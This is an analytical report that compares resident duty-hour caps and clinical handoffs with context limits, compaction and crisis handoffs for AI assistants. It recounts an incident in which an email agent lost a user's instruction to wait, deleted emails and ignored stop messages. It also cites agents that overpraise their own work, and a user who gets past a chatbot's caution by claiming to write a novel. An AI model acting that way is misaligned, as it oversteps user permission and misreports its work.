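Deaths are also a blunt measure of an intern's performance, because interns are the most junior doctors on a team and other staff catch many of their errors. Surgical interns spend less than half their time in the operating room, so the surgical trial, FIRST, might have found little effect on complications even if tired interns were making many more mistakes on the wards. Neither trial specified how programmes should organise shorter shifts, and FIRST did not record how many patients each resident had. The 16-hour schedule could have helped in some hospitals and done harm in others, depending on how well it was run.

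In the iCOMPARE trial, interns with flexible hours, which allowed longer shifts, were less satisfied with their education than interns with standard hours, while programme directors were more satisfied with flexible hours (Bennett, 2018, *Education Outcomes in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*). Both groups of interns spent about the same proportion of their time on patient care and education.

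FIRST and iCOMPARE give regulators no clear reason to prefer either rule. If patients do equally well under both, the ACGME could let each programme choose, as it did in 2017. It could also have kept the 16-hour limit, because interns preferred the standard rules and patients came to no apparent harm. The choice depends on whether supporters of a cap must prove that it helps or opponents must prove that it is unnecessary.

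### More errors on shorter shifts

Christopher Landrigan, Charles Czeisler and others from the Boston trial then tested shorter shifts in six paediatric intensive care units across the United States. Their trial, ROSTERS, ran from 2013 to 2017. It studied residents in their second year or later, because the ACGME's changing rules for interns did not apply to them.

Each unit used both schedules, in random order. One included some shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other capped shifts at 16 hours. Residents had four months to get used to each schedule before eight months of data collection. Observers followed the residents for 72,102 hours. As in Boston, doctors who did not know which schedule was in use classified the suspected errors.

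Residents made 23 per cent more serious errors per patient-day on the shorter shifts, or 53 per cent more after adjustment for hospital and study period. The researchers had expected the shorter shifts to reduce errors. The table compares the two trials, with the figure for the long schedule first.

| | Boston, 2004 | ROSTERS, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two adult units in one hospital | Six paediatric units |
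| Doctors | First-year residents | Second-year residents and above |
| Weekly hours | 77–81 to 60–63 (scheduled) | 68.4 to 61.9 (worked) |
| Extra sleep on shorter shifts | Nearly an hour a day | About half an hour a day |
| Staffing | Researchers added a fourth intern | Each hospital made its own arrangements |
| Serious errors by these doctors, per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 to 100.1 | 79.0 to 97.1 |
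| Serious errors by all staff, per 1,000 patient-days | 193.2 to 158.4 | 131.5 to 181.3 |

More fatigue can't easily explain the increase in errors, because the limit left residents better rested, as its designers intended. On the short schedule, they slept less than four hours in 9 per cent of 24-hour periods, compared with 25 per cent on the long one, and they did better on tests of alertness.

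The effect also varied widely among the six hospitals, so another hospital considering shorter shifts could not have relied on the average. On shorter shifts, the rate of serious errors was 1.51 times as high in one unit, 2.38 times in another and 5.90 times in a third. Two units had no clear change, and in the remaining unit the rate fell by about three-quarters.

Residents in ROSTERS averaged 6.7 patients on the long schedule and 8.8 on the short one, 31 per cent more. Their weekly hours fell by only about 10 per cent, so the shorter hours alone would not explain all the extra patients. The way hospitals rearranged their staff probably added to the load. Landrigan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that safety in intensive care may deteriorate when a doctor has more than seven patients a day, a level the average exceeded only on the short schedule.

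Some units had little room for more work. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Czeisler says residents at one site had four or five patients each, while those at another already had ten before the schedule changed. He argues that increasing a load of ten patients by a quarter can take a unit to "a breaking point".

Shorter shifts also meant that residents handed over more patients each evening, and handoffs can cause errors. But handoffs increased in all six units, including the one that became much safer.

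### What the adjustment for workload did

Landrigan and colleagues tried to estimate how the two schedules would compare if each resident had the same number of patients. The answer depended heavily on how they put workload into the calculation:

- With workload as a continuous number, shorter shifts had 46 per cent fewer serious errors.
- With workload divided into four bands, they had 26 per cent fewer.
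- With workload divided into three bands, they had 32 per cent more.

The result changes direction when researchers use three bands instead of four, so we can't use it to determine how much of the increase in errors came from workload. The first estimate is impressive by itself, and it is the basis for the statement in the paper's abstract that the increase disappeared after adjustment. The paper does describe the model as unstable and the finding as exploratory. The title of the news release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which "traces" the errors to workload, is too confident.

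A shortage of data on workload is probably part of the problem. The researchers calculated patients per resident only once for each unit on each schedule, which gave them 12 figures. Workload tended to rise when shifts became shorter, and with so few figures it was hard to separate the effects of the two. The effect of the schedule also seemed to depend on workload, which a single adjusted figure cannot show.

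Across the six hospitals, the three units where residents had the most patients at the start were the only ones that got worse, and the unit where they had the fewest was the only one that improved. If workload had nothing to do with the results, this pattern would arise about once in 60 times. But the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and six hospitals can differ in many other ways, such as how closely senior doctors supervise residents.

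Adjusting for workload also changes the question. The unadjusted result describes what happened when hospitals shortened shifts and made their own staffing arrangements, while the adjusted result estimates what would have happened if they had also kept the number of patients per resident constant. The unadjusted result is more relevant to a hospital director who has no money for more residents.

### What shorter shifts did for the doctors

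A duty limit can be worthwhile even if patients gain nothing from it. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, summarise a study by Weaver and colleagues of first-year residents under the 2011 rules. Shorter shifts and working weeks were associated with 24 per cent fewer car crashes, over 40 per cent fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects, and 18 per cent fewer lapses of attention. The study was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed. But a resident who has been awake all night still has to drive home, without a senior colleague to catch mistakes.

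An earlier review that Daitch and colleagues cite also linked long hours to road accidents and needle injuries, though its findings on mood disorders and general health were inconclusive. Randomised trials of fatigue are less consistent. In one, emergency doctors showed cognitive changes after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. Another found no significant difference in overnight sleepiness, fatigue or burnout between schedules.

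### Hours on paper and hours worked

All of this assumes that a cap changes how long doctors actually work. Residents commonly log their own hours, and an honest record of a long shift can cause trouble for them or their programme. In *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, emergency medicine educators note that residents may stay late for a sick patient but must document the reason, and complain that this paperwork often works as a punishment. A resident can avoid it by staying late and recording the scheduled finishing time.

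Such under-reporting would make residents appear to follow a limit more closely than they do, and could also make the limit look ineffective. Suppose residents cut their week from 90 hours to 87 but report 80. A researcher who relied on the logs might conclude that working ten fewer hours had done nothing for patients, when residents had actually cut only three. The Japanese review describes an American study of paediatric residents whose sleep and working hours did not change significantly after new restrictions. Whatever the reason, that study could not have shown the effect of shorter hours.

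The Boston trial avoided this problem by measuring the interns' hours. Interns often stayed past the end of their shifts on both schedules, but worked nearly 20 fewer hours a week on the new one.

### Later evidence and reforms abroad

Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies published up to January 2024, of which eight were randomised trials and 84 came from the United States. When they pooled the studies that reported deaths within 30 days, the odds of dying were 11 per cent lower with shorter shifts, in both surgical and non-surgical specialties. For limits of 16 hours or less, the odds were 16 per cent lower.

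These figures probably overstate the reforms' benefits. Many of the studies compared patients before and after a new rule, and hospital care may have improved over the same years for unrelated reasons. When Daitch and colleagues left out studies that covered more than five years, the benefit in non-surgical specialties disappeared. The randomised trials showed no benefit either. The risk of death was 1.02 times as high under shorter shifts, with a plausible range from 1.00 to 1.05, and complications did not change significantly. The reviewers rated seven of the eight trials, and 95 per cent of the other studies, at high risk of bias.

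Europe, New Zealand and some Canadian provinces limit doctors to far fewer hours than the 80 a week allowed in the United States, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for iCOMPARE. The European Union has enforced a 48-hour limit in healthcare since 2009. In a British study that the Japanese review describes, junior doctors who worked no more than 48 hours a week were less likely to make errors than colleagues who worked 56. Doctors can therefore be trained without 80-hour weeks, although countries with shorter weeks may need more doctors or longer training.

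In 2023 Israel began piloting shifts of 19 to 21 hours in selected non-surgical departments of hospitals outside the main centres. Some of the hospitals reportedly went back to 24-hour shifts because they lacked staff, money and supervisors.

### When a cap helped and when it backfired

Shorter shifts reduced errors in Boston, where interns gained nearly an hour of sleep a day and the hospital had another intern to share the work. There is little reason to expect safer care from a rule that barely changes how much doctors sleep, as in iCOMPARE. A rule can even make care more dangerous if it gives rested doctors too many patients, as may have happened in three of the ROSTERS units.

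The extra work does not always fall on the doctors whose hours the rule limits. One review of the 2011 reforms, which Daitch and colleagues cite, found that clinical responsibilities had moved from junior surgical residents to senior ones. A study that counted only the juniors' errors could miss mistakes by their overloaded seniors. Shorter shifts may not relieve the juniors either. In another study, more residents with over eight patients had burnout after the change, although the overall burnout rate did not differ significantly.

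A cap on an AI assistant also shifts work elsewhere, and the result depends on who receives it. If the same model continues with a fresh context, workload compression is hardly a concern, because the operator can run another copy as long as it has the computing power. But if the cap sends distressed users to a fixed number of counsellors, each counsellor will have more people to help, much as the ROSTERS residents had more patients. If users aren't referred to anyone, they may turn to a friend, a less careful chatbot or no one. A lawmaker who limits conversations to 60 minutes should therefore also decide who is responsible for the user afterwards, taking into account how many other people that person is already looking after.

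## What is lost when work or a conversation changes hands

A night doctor who takes over a ward can read every patient's chart and examine anyone who looks unwell. But the day doctor has also formed impressions that may not be in the chart, and the night doctor learns of them only if the two talk.

Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure has dropped from 130 to 118 to 106 over the afternoon. The day doctor is worried, has sent off a blood test and knows that the patient is allergic to a common antibiotic. In a hurried handoff, the day doctor might say only "pressure a bit low, bloods pending", which omits the allergy and understates the worry. The night doctor will measure 106, which is normal for many people, without knowing that it was 130 at lunchtime. Neither doctor has said who will check the blood test, so each may leave it to the other.

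Duty limits put the handoff at the end of a shift. Harvard Medical School notes in an article on handoffs that staff may then be tired and rushed, and therefore more likely to leave out something important. The night doctors who take over are responsible for more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and have less supervision, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*.

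### The value of a fresh look

A newcomer can also notice what the first person has missed. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia in the morning may interpret every later symptom as a sign of pneumonia, while a colleague who arrives in the evening has no earlier diagnosis of their own to defend.

*The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* (Agarwala and Lane-Fall, 2017) describes a 1982 study by Cooper and colleagues of more than 1,000 critical incidents during anaesthesia. In 96 of them, one anaesthetist had relieved another. The relief led to the discovery of an error or other lapse in 28 cases and helped to cause the incident in 10. These counts show that a handoff can expose mistakes as well as cause them. They can't show whether relief makes patients safer overall, because people may notice a dramatic rescue more readily than a fact that nobody passed on.

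Other hospital departments provide similar evidence. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* cites an earlier study by the same researchers, which looked for factors that protected emergency patients from harm. The only one it found was the involvement of more than one doctor, through either a handoff or a trainee working alongside a senior colleague. The paper also cites a study of intensive care in which the odds of death were 23 per cent lower for each day with a different doctor covering the night.

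Short breaks may offer some of this benefit at less risk, since the first anaesthetist comes back. Agarwala and Lane-Fall cite a study of more than 140,000 operations in which short breaks were associated with 6.7 per cent fewer adverse outcomes. Hospitals that can spare someone to cover breaks may also have more staff available in an emergency, so the breaks may not account for the whole difference.

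A fresh look depends on access to the evidence. The relieving anaesthetist in Cooper's study could look at the patient and the equipment. Given only a note that all was well, they would probably have missed the first anaesthetist's mistake.

### Unfamiliar doctors and preventable harm

Five years after New York restricted residents' hours, Petersen, Brennan and colleagues warned in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?* (1994) that such limits might harm continuity of care. They studied all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service of an urban teaching hospital over four months. Doctors confidentially reported complications of treatment that prolonged a patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Three specialists reviewed the reports and judged 54 of the complications potentially preventable.

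The researchers compared each affected patient with two similar patients. A doctor from another team was covering 26 per cent of the affected patients at the time of the event, but only 12 per cent of the comparison patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, including how ill the patients were, the odds of a preventable complication were 6.1 times as high under cross-cover. The plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 26.7, because only about 14 of the 54 affected patients were under cross-cover.

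*Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (Fletcher, Singh and Schapira, 2016) found no relationship between changes of resident and adverse events at three sites. Hospitals may have become better at handoffs in the 22 years between the studies, or Petersen's small sample may have made the danger look greater than it was. Neither study randomly assigned patients to have a change of doctor.

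### Changing anaesthetists during surgery

Surgery offers a clearer test, because the handoff happens at a definite time and an unconscious patient can't fill in what the first doctor forgot. Researchers in Ontario examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 of these operations, or 1.9 per cent, one anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return.

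Within 30 days, 44 per cent of the patients with a handoff died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Much of this gap arose because the patients with a handoff had longer and more urgent operations. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the figures were 36 and 29 per cent, or about one extra bad outcome for every 15 handoffs. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, which covered 102,156 heart operations in the same province, also found more deaths among patients whose anaesthetist changed.

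But the HandiCAP trial, reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), found no such harm. Researchers at 12 German centres randomly assigned 1,817 patients with serious existing illness to have a complete handoff during major surgery or to keep the same anaesthetist. The combined outcome, again death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days, occurred in 30 per cent of patients with a handoff and 33 per cent of those without one.

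Bad outcomes were 2.5 percentage points less common in the handoff group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes to 1.9 points more, so an increase like Ontario's 6.8 points is very unlikely for the patients and hospitals in the trial. Nineteen patients died in the handoff group and 30 in the other, a difference that could also be due to chance.

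### Why the studies disagree

Trouble during an operation can cause a handoff as well as result from one. If heavy bleeding extends a three-hour operation to six hours, the anaesthetist's shift may end in the fifth hour and a colleague may take over. The records will then show a handoff and a complication, although the bleeding came first. The Ontario researchers adjusted for the length of surgery, but hospital records can't capture everything that makes an operation go badly. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides which patients have a handoff.

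O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, show how much the adjustments matter. They analysed 12,111 operations at two American hospitals. Operations in which the senior anaesthetist changed averaged 246 minutes, compared with 131 for the rest.

| What the analysis took into account | Odds of a complication with a change of senior anaesthetist, relative to no change |
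|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.58 |
| Age, sex and general health | 1.51 |
| Also the length, complexity and timing of surgery | 1.05 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. But if handoffs themselves made surgery longer, adjusting for its length would hide some of the harm they caused.

A recent review appears to restore the case against handoffs, but its main figure is doubtful. In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) combined eight studies of death and complications, including HandiCAP, and found a 44 per cent higher risk with a handoff, a figure they describe as adjusted. Yet in their own table of adjusted results, three of the eight studies found a lower risk with a handoff, and another three found an increase of less than 10 per cent. It is hard to see how these results could average 44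 per cent unless the review included some unadjusted figures.

HandiCAP's handoffs may also have been safer than many elsewhere. In the German system, a supervising anaesthetist oversees three or four operating rooms, so someone besides the person taking over may already know the patient. In Ontario, one doctor typically looks after one patient directly. The trial also excluded surgery at night and at weekends, according to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of an investigator's talk. None of the hospitals used a standard handoff protocol, but the investigators told staff what information to pass on.

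The trial is good evidence that handing over a patient's care need not harm the patient when it happens in the daytime, with the monitors in view and a supervisor nearby. None of these conditions are present when a chatbot passes a suicidal user to a stranger at one in the morning.

### The I-PASS format

Hospitals can also try to improve the handoff itself. I-PASS is a format for doing so that Amy Starmer and her team developed in 2011. Each letter stands for something the two doctors must cover:

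- **Illness severity.** The outgoing doctor begins with how sick the patient is, so that a warning does not get lost among the details.
- **Patient summary.** This covers why the patient came to hospital, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan. It is the place to mention a trend.
- **Action list.** The outgoing doctor lists what remains to be done, ideally with a name and a time for each task, or states that there is nothing to do.
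- **Situation awareness and contingency planning.** The outgoing doctor explains what might go wrong and what to do about it, preferably in the form "if this happens, then do that".
- **Synthesis by receiver.** The incoming doctor restates the main points and can ask questions, which gives the outgoing doctor a chance to correct mistakes.

In the earlier example, the day doctor would start by saying that the patient might be deteriorating, then give all three blood pressure readings and the allergy. The doctors would agree that the night doctor will check the blood test at nine, and they would decide what to do if the pressure falls below 100. The night doctor would then repeat this back.

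*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a test of the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards at nine hospitals. The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured errors for another six, reviewing 10,740 admissions in all. Medical errors fell 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

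The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. But injuries that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the researchers had not simply become less thorough at finding harm. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. One hospital roughly halved its error rate, and without it the overall reduction would have been about 17 per cent. Since the programme also included workshops, role-play and feedback from senior doctors, we can't attribute the result to the five letters alone.

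*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, extended I-PASS to adult wards and community hospitals and covered 2,735 residents at 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20 to 66 per cent, and the share of written ones from 10 to 74 per cent. Residents reported 47 per cent fewer injuries from poor handoffs, with minor injuries falling from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year and major ones from 1.7 to 0.9.

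The follow-up included more hospitals than the nine-hospital study, but it is weaker evidence about harm. In the earlier study, nurses searched the records, and doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The follow-up relied on reports from residents who knew that their hospital was trying to improve handoffs. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although statisticians not involved in the company did the analysis.

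Better communication does not always measurably benefit patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs and found that most of the required elements were still better 18 months later. However, readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

### From one AI session to the next

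An AI agent can hand work to itself through compaction or a fresh start, after which the model continuing the work has only the information that carries over. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the software around a model that manages its context and tools.

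| Method | What carries over | What disappears | Typical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of the older text | Most of the original wording | A warning or condition vanishes while the work continues |
| Fresh start with a handoff note | The note and any saved files | The conversation itself | The next session misjudges what remains to be done |
| Fresh start without a note | The operator's standing instructions | Everything the user said | The user has to explain again, and earlier signs of danger are lost |

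The resulting mistakes resemble those on a hospital ward. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's article, describes agents that run out of context halfway through a feature and leave broken code with no explanation. A later session may see how much work is finished and wrongly conclude that the project is complete. An action list would help with both problems, especially if it recorded which features had passed a test rather than which the agent believed it had finished.

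An agent's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute for a test. When Anthropic asked agents to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a human could see that it was mediocre. A handoff note by the same agent could be just as flattering. The next session needs the code and the test results to catch any overstatement, much as a relieving anaesthetist needs to see the monitors.

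Losing text can also be useful. Anthropic describes a model's attention as limited and advises engineers to find the smallest amount of highly informative text that will produce the desired result. A fresh start removes false leads, repeated demands and the assistant's earlier bad replies. In the simulated mental health conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues studied, replacing just one bad reply made later replies slightly safer.

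Compaction removes less of the context than a fresh start does. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not solve the problem, so the company's engineers had the harness clear the context completely and give the next session a handoff document. This worked, but made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive to run.

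The right method can change with the model. Anthropic later tried the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and its *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date. A law that required a restart after a set number of turns might impose extra handoffs, and the losses that come with them, to fix a fault that newer models no longer had.

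A summary can also present a doubtful claim as fact. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to discuss a dangerous subject by claiming to be writing a novel, and the full conversation contains several hints that the novel doesn't exist. A summary might say only "helping the user research a novel", which leaves out those hints, so the model could be easier to mislead in the next session. Operators can reduce this risk by recording who made a claim and by keeping the original conversation where the model can search it, which a hospital can't do with everything a departing doctor remembers.

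### The email agent that lost an instruction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a handoff of this kind that went wrong. Yue had been using OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a Mac mini, to manage email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

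Yue's real inbox was much larger, and its contents triggered compaction. Yue wrote that during the compaction "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The agent then began deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot showing a command with a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

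Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly puts it at more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) writes in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails, and attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue.

That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Yue had tried to remove every instruction to be proactive, and wondered afterwards whether one had remained. Compaction also does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop, since these presumably arrived after the summary and so could not have been omitted from it.

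Still, the case illustrates why losing a condition can be worse than losing a fact. An agent that loses a folder's name will probably search for it or ask. If it loses an instruction to wait, it may not notice that anything is missing, and the rest of the summary still describes a job to finish. A summary that focuses on progress could easily leave out such an instruction, because waiting for permission does not look like progress.

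One remedy is to keep such conditions out of the text that gets compacted. 3DTested points out that rules in the agent's separate memory file effectively survive compaction. It also mentions suggestions to limit how much damage the agent can do, or to have a second agent monitor the first. It would be safer still if the email program refused any deletion until the user approved it. The condition would then hold even if the model never read it, just as a timer outside the model works regardless of what the user writes.

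I-PASS would help too. An instruction such as "Do not delete anything without approval" belongs near the top of the handoff, and the new session could restate its limits before acting. The harness could compare the restatement with a saved copy of the user's instructions and stop the work if the two did not match.

### From a chatbot to a person

A chatbot that gives a distressed user a phone number after three hours of conversation has made a referral. The user must decide to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again, because the counsellor knows nothing about the conversation. In a live transfer, a counsellor joins or takes over the conversation while the user is still there, ideally with a short summary of what has been said. The counsellor accepts responsibility before the chatbot withdraws.

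A referral lacks the I-PASS step of synthesis by the receiver, because nobody has received anything. The chatbot may record that it gave the number, but the crisis line has no record of a user who never calls. If the company then ends the session because an hour has passed, the user may be left without any support.

People can drop out at every step when they are referred to a counsellor. If 80 per cent of users continue at each of four steps (reading the message, deciding to call, placing the call and staying on the line until someone answers), only 41 per cent will speak to a counsellor. A live transfer removes the need to find a phone and place a call, but some users will leave when they learn that a human is about to join, and others will give up while they wait.

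There is little public evidence about how many chatbot users drop out between being offered crisis help and talking to a person. Oregon will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they make each year, but that count won't show how many users reached a counsellor. Jennifer Lockman doubts that people who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts would act on a chatbot's suggestion. Her doubt is a reason to expect some users to drop out, but it doesn't tell us how many do. To measure this, a company would need to record how many users it offered help, how many accepted, how many reached a person and how many stayed long enough to talk. It could then randomly offer some users a live transfer and others a number with a direct link, provided that everyone in immediate danger got the fastest help available.

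Agarwala and Lane-Fall describe research on space shuttle mission control, nuclear power plants and dispatch centres, where staff avoided handing over responsibility during critical activities and made it clear who was in charge. For a chatbot, following this practice would mean keeping the conversation open until the counsellor has replied, even if a time limit expires first.

A counsellor who takes over a conversation from a chatbot needs to know how serious the danger is, how it has changed and what help the user has already refused. The chatbot should also pass on a few of the user's own words, so that the counsellor can take a fresh look and is less likely to repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

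When a chatbot hands a user over to a counsellor, it should not pass on every detail of the conversation. A user who has spent the evening discussing a divorce, a debt, a medical condition and suicidal thoughts may want the counsellor to know only about the suicidal thoughts. If there is time, the chatbot can show the user its summary and ask permission to send it. A user who refuses should still be able to speak to someone, even if they have to start from the beginning.

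### A crisis handoff rewritten

Suppose a 24-year-old has been writing to a chatbot since 10 p.m. At 12:30 a.m. the chatbot transfers the conversation with this note: "User upset after losing job. Gave crisis number. Seems calmer now." A counsellor with several people waiting might reasonably leave this user until last.

The same handoff in I-PASS form could read as follows.

| Part | Note to the counsellor |
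|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent. The user says they want to die tonight and have the means at home. |
| Patient summary | Aged 24, alone, lost their job on Monday. Tired and hopeless at 10:00. Said at 11:30 that their family would be "better off". Asked at 11:50 who could take their dog; the assistant answered without asking why. Stated the intention to die at 12:20. Refused a crisis line at 11:30 because they did not want to phone. Messages are now shorter, for unknown reasons. |
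| Action list | Counsellor: reply now and ask about immediate safety. Assistant: stay in the conversation until the counsellor has replied. Nobody has contacted the user's family or emergency services. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If the user leaves, call the number they agreed to share. If they say they have begun to act, contact emergency services. A sister lives nearby, and the user is willing to hear from her. |
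| Synthesis by receiver | Counsellor: restate the danger and the next step, then accept the case. If nobody accepts within one minute, the system alerts another counsellor. |

The original note was not exactly false, but it left out the danger and described shorter messages as a sign of calm. The new version includes the trend and the fact that the assistant missed a warning. It also specifies who must do what, including if the user disappears. A crisis service would need to adapt the details to its own procedures. The I-PASS studies tested handoffs between doctors, not from software to counsellors.

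The counsellor can briefly summarise what the chatbot has passed on and ask the user whether it is right. The user can then correct mistakes without retelling the whole story. This check should not delay asking whether the user is safe right now.

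## When a fixed limit prevents more harm than its handoffs cause

Even a careful handoff can lose something, and a fixed limit forces handoffs in conversations that were going well. The limit is worth having only if it prevents enough failures to make up for what those handoffs lose. Engineers face a similar choice with machine parts, because replacing a part that still works costs money, but waiting until it breaks may cost more.

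Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, worked out the best timing for two maintenance policies. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, describes the one closer to a cap on conversations, in which the owner replaces a machine at regular intervals. If it breaks down in between, a mechanic does just enough to get it running again, and its chance of another breakdown doesn't change. A conversation is similar if the assistant gives a bad reply and the user carries on.

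### Harm per turn

Let h(t) be the hazard at turn t after a fresh start. Its sum over the first T turns, H(T), is the average number of serious failures in those turns. Let L be the harm of one failure and K the harm of one handoff.

Under a cap of T turns, each stretch of T turns brings one handoff and, on average, H(T) failures. The average harm per turn is therefore

[K + L·H(T)] / T

A short cap spreads the harm of each handoff over only a few turns. A long cap lets the conversation run into later turns, which may be more dangerous. If the hazard is rising, it makes sense to continue while the next turn does less harm than the average turn so far, and to stop when the two are equal. Setting L·h(T) equal to the average and rearranging gives the rule for the best cap:

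T·h(T) − H(T) = K/L

The left side measures how much safer the T turns were than if every turn had been as dangerous as the final one. Only the ratio K/L matters, so neither kind of harm needs an absolute value. If K/L is 0.01, a hundred handoffs do as much harm as one failure. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from a real assistant.

### Constant, rising and levelling hazards

If the hazard stays constant at a, the average harm per turn is K/T + aL, which keeps falling as T grows. No cap helps, because each handoff adds harm without reducing the hazard.

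Now suppose the hazard rises by the same amount b at every turn, so that h(t) = a + bt. Then H(T) = aT + bT²/2, the left side of the rule comes to bT²/2, and the best cap is

T = √(2K/(bL))

If b is 0.0002 and K/L is 0.01, the best cap is 10 turns. If K/L is instead 0.16, so that about six handoffs do as much harm as one failure, the best cap is 40 turns. Nakagawa also gives a rule for machines that run in separate steps, which gives the same two caps when applied to whole turns.

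The starting risk a has dropped out of the formula. If two chatbots' hazards climb at the same rate, they should have the same cap, even if one is dangerous from the first turn and the other starts out nearly safe, because starting over can't remove a risk that is present from the first turn. A high overall failure rate therefore doesn't by itself justify a shorter cap, though it is a reason to want a better model.

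A hazard might also climb early and then level off, following h(t) = a + Δ(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Here Δ is the total rise, and the time constant τ is the number of turns in which about 63 per cent of it happens. After a restart, the hazard stays below its plateau for a while. That shortfall totals Δτ over all later turns, so one handoff can prevent at most Δτ failures. A finite best cap exists only if K/L is below Δτ.

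With Δ = 0.005 and τ = 3, the threshold is 0.015. The best cap is about 7 turns when K/L is 0.01, but there is no best cap when K/L is 0.02. A best cap always exists if the hazard keeps rising without limit. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) restates the classical result that such a hazard gives a unique best replacement time when the owner also replaces the system whenever it fails.

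The table shows the harm under each cap, in failures per 1,000 turns, for a = 0.001. Each handoff counts as a hundredth of a failure (K/L = 0.01).

| Cap | Constant hazard | Steadily rising hazard | Hazard that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 turns | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 7 turns | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 turns | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 turns | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 50 turns | 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
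| No cap | 1.0 | Grows with the conversation | 6.0 |

If the hazard rises steadily, a cap at half or twice the best length adds only about a sixth to the harm, so a lawmaker could set an imprecise cap and still reduce harm. But a two-turn cap does as much harm as a fifty-turn one. If the hazard levels off, even the best cap prevents only about a twelfth of the harm, and a two-turn cap does more harm than no cap. The simulated attackers in Salmani and Lewis's study produced roughly the second pattern, with a steep decline over the first few replies and a slow one afterwards.

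### The shape depends on the model

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of up to 20 steps, the model chose whether to wait or eat the marshmallow, and eating it ended the run. From 84,540 runs, the researchers estimated the probability that a model would give in at each step if it had waited until then.

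Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had a nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in early. The hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and again late in the run. For a model with only an early peak, the restarts alone would make a cap harmful.

Telling a model to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at a given step by 8.65. Nearly a fifth of the models that gave in late attributed this to tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people talk about waiting, rather than running out of some resource.

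The differences between these models suggest that a cap fitted to one could be useless or harmful for the next. The evidence is limited, because the models are small or old by now and the task, which involved an imaginary marshmallow, could not hurt anyone.

### When a handoff does not restore the starting risk

The formula assumes that every handoff returns the hazard to its starting level. Nakagawa notes that almost all maintenance models had likewise assumed that servicing leaves a machine as good as new, and that this is often untrue. In one of his alternative models, servicing restores the machine with a certain probability and otherwise changes nothing. A chatbot handoff would change nothing if, for instance, the user pasted the whole old conversation into the new session.

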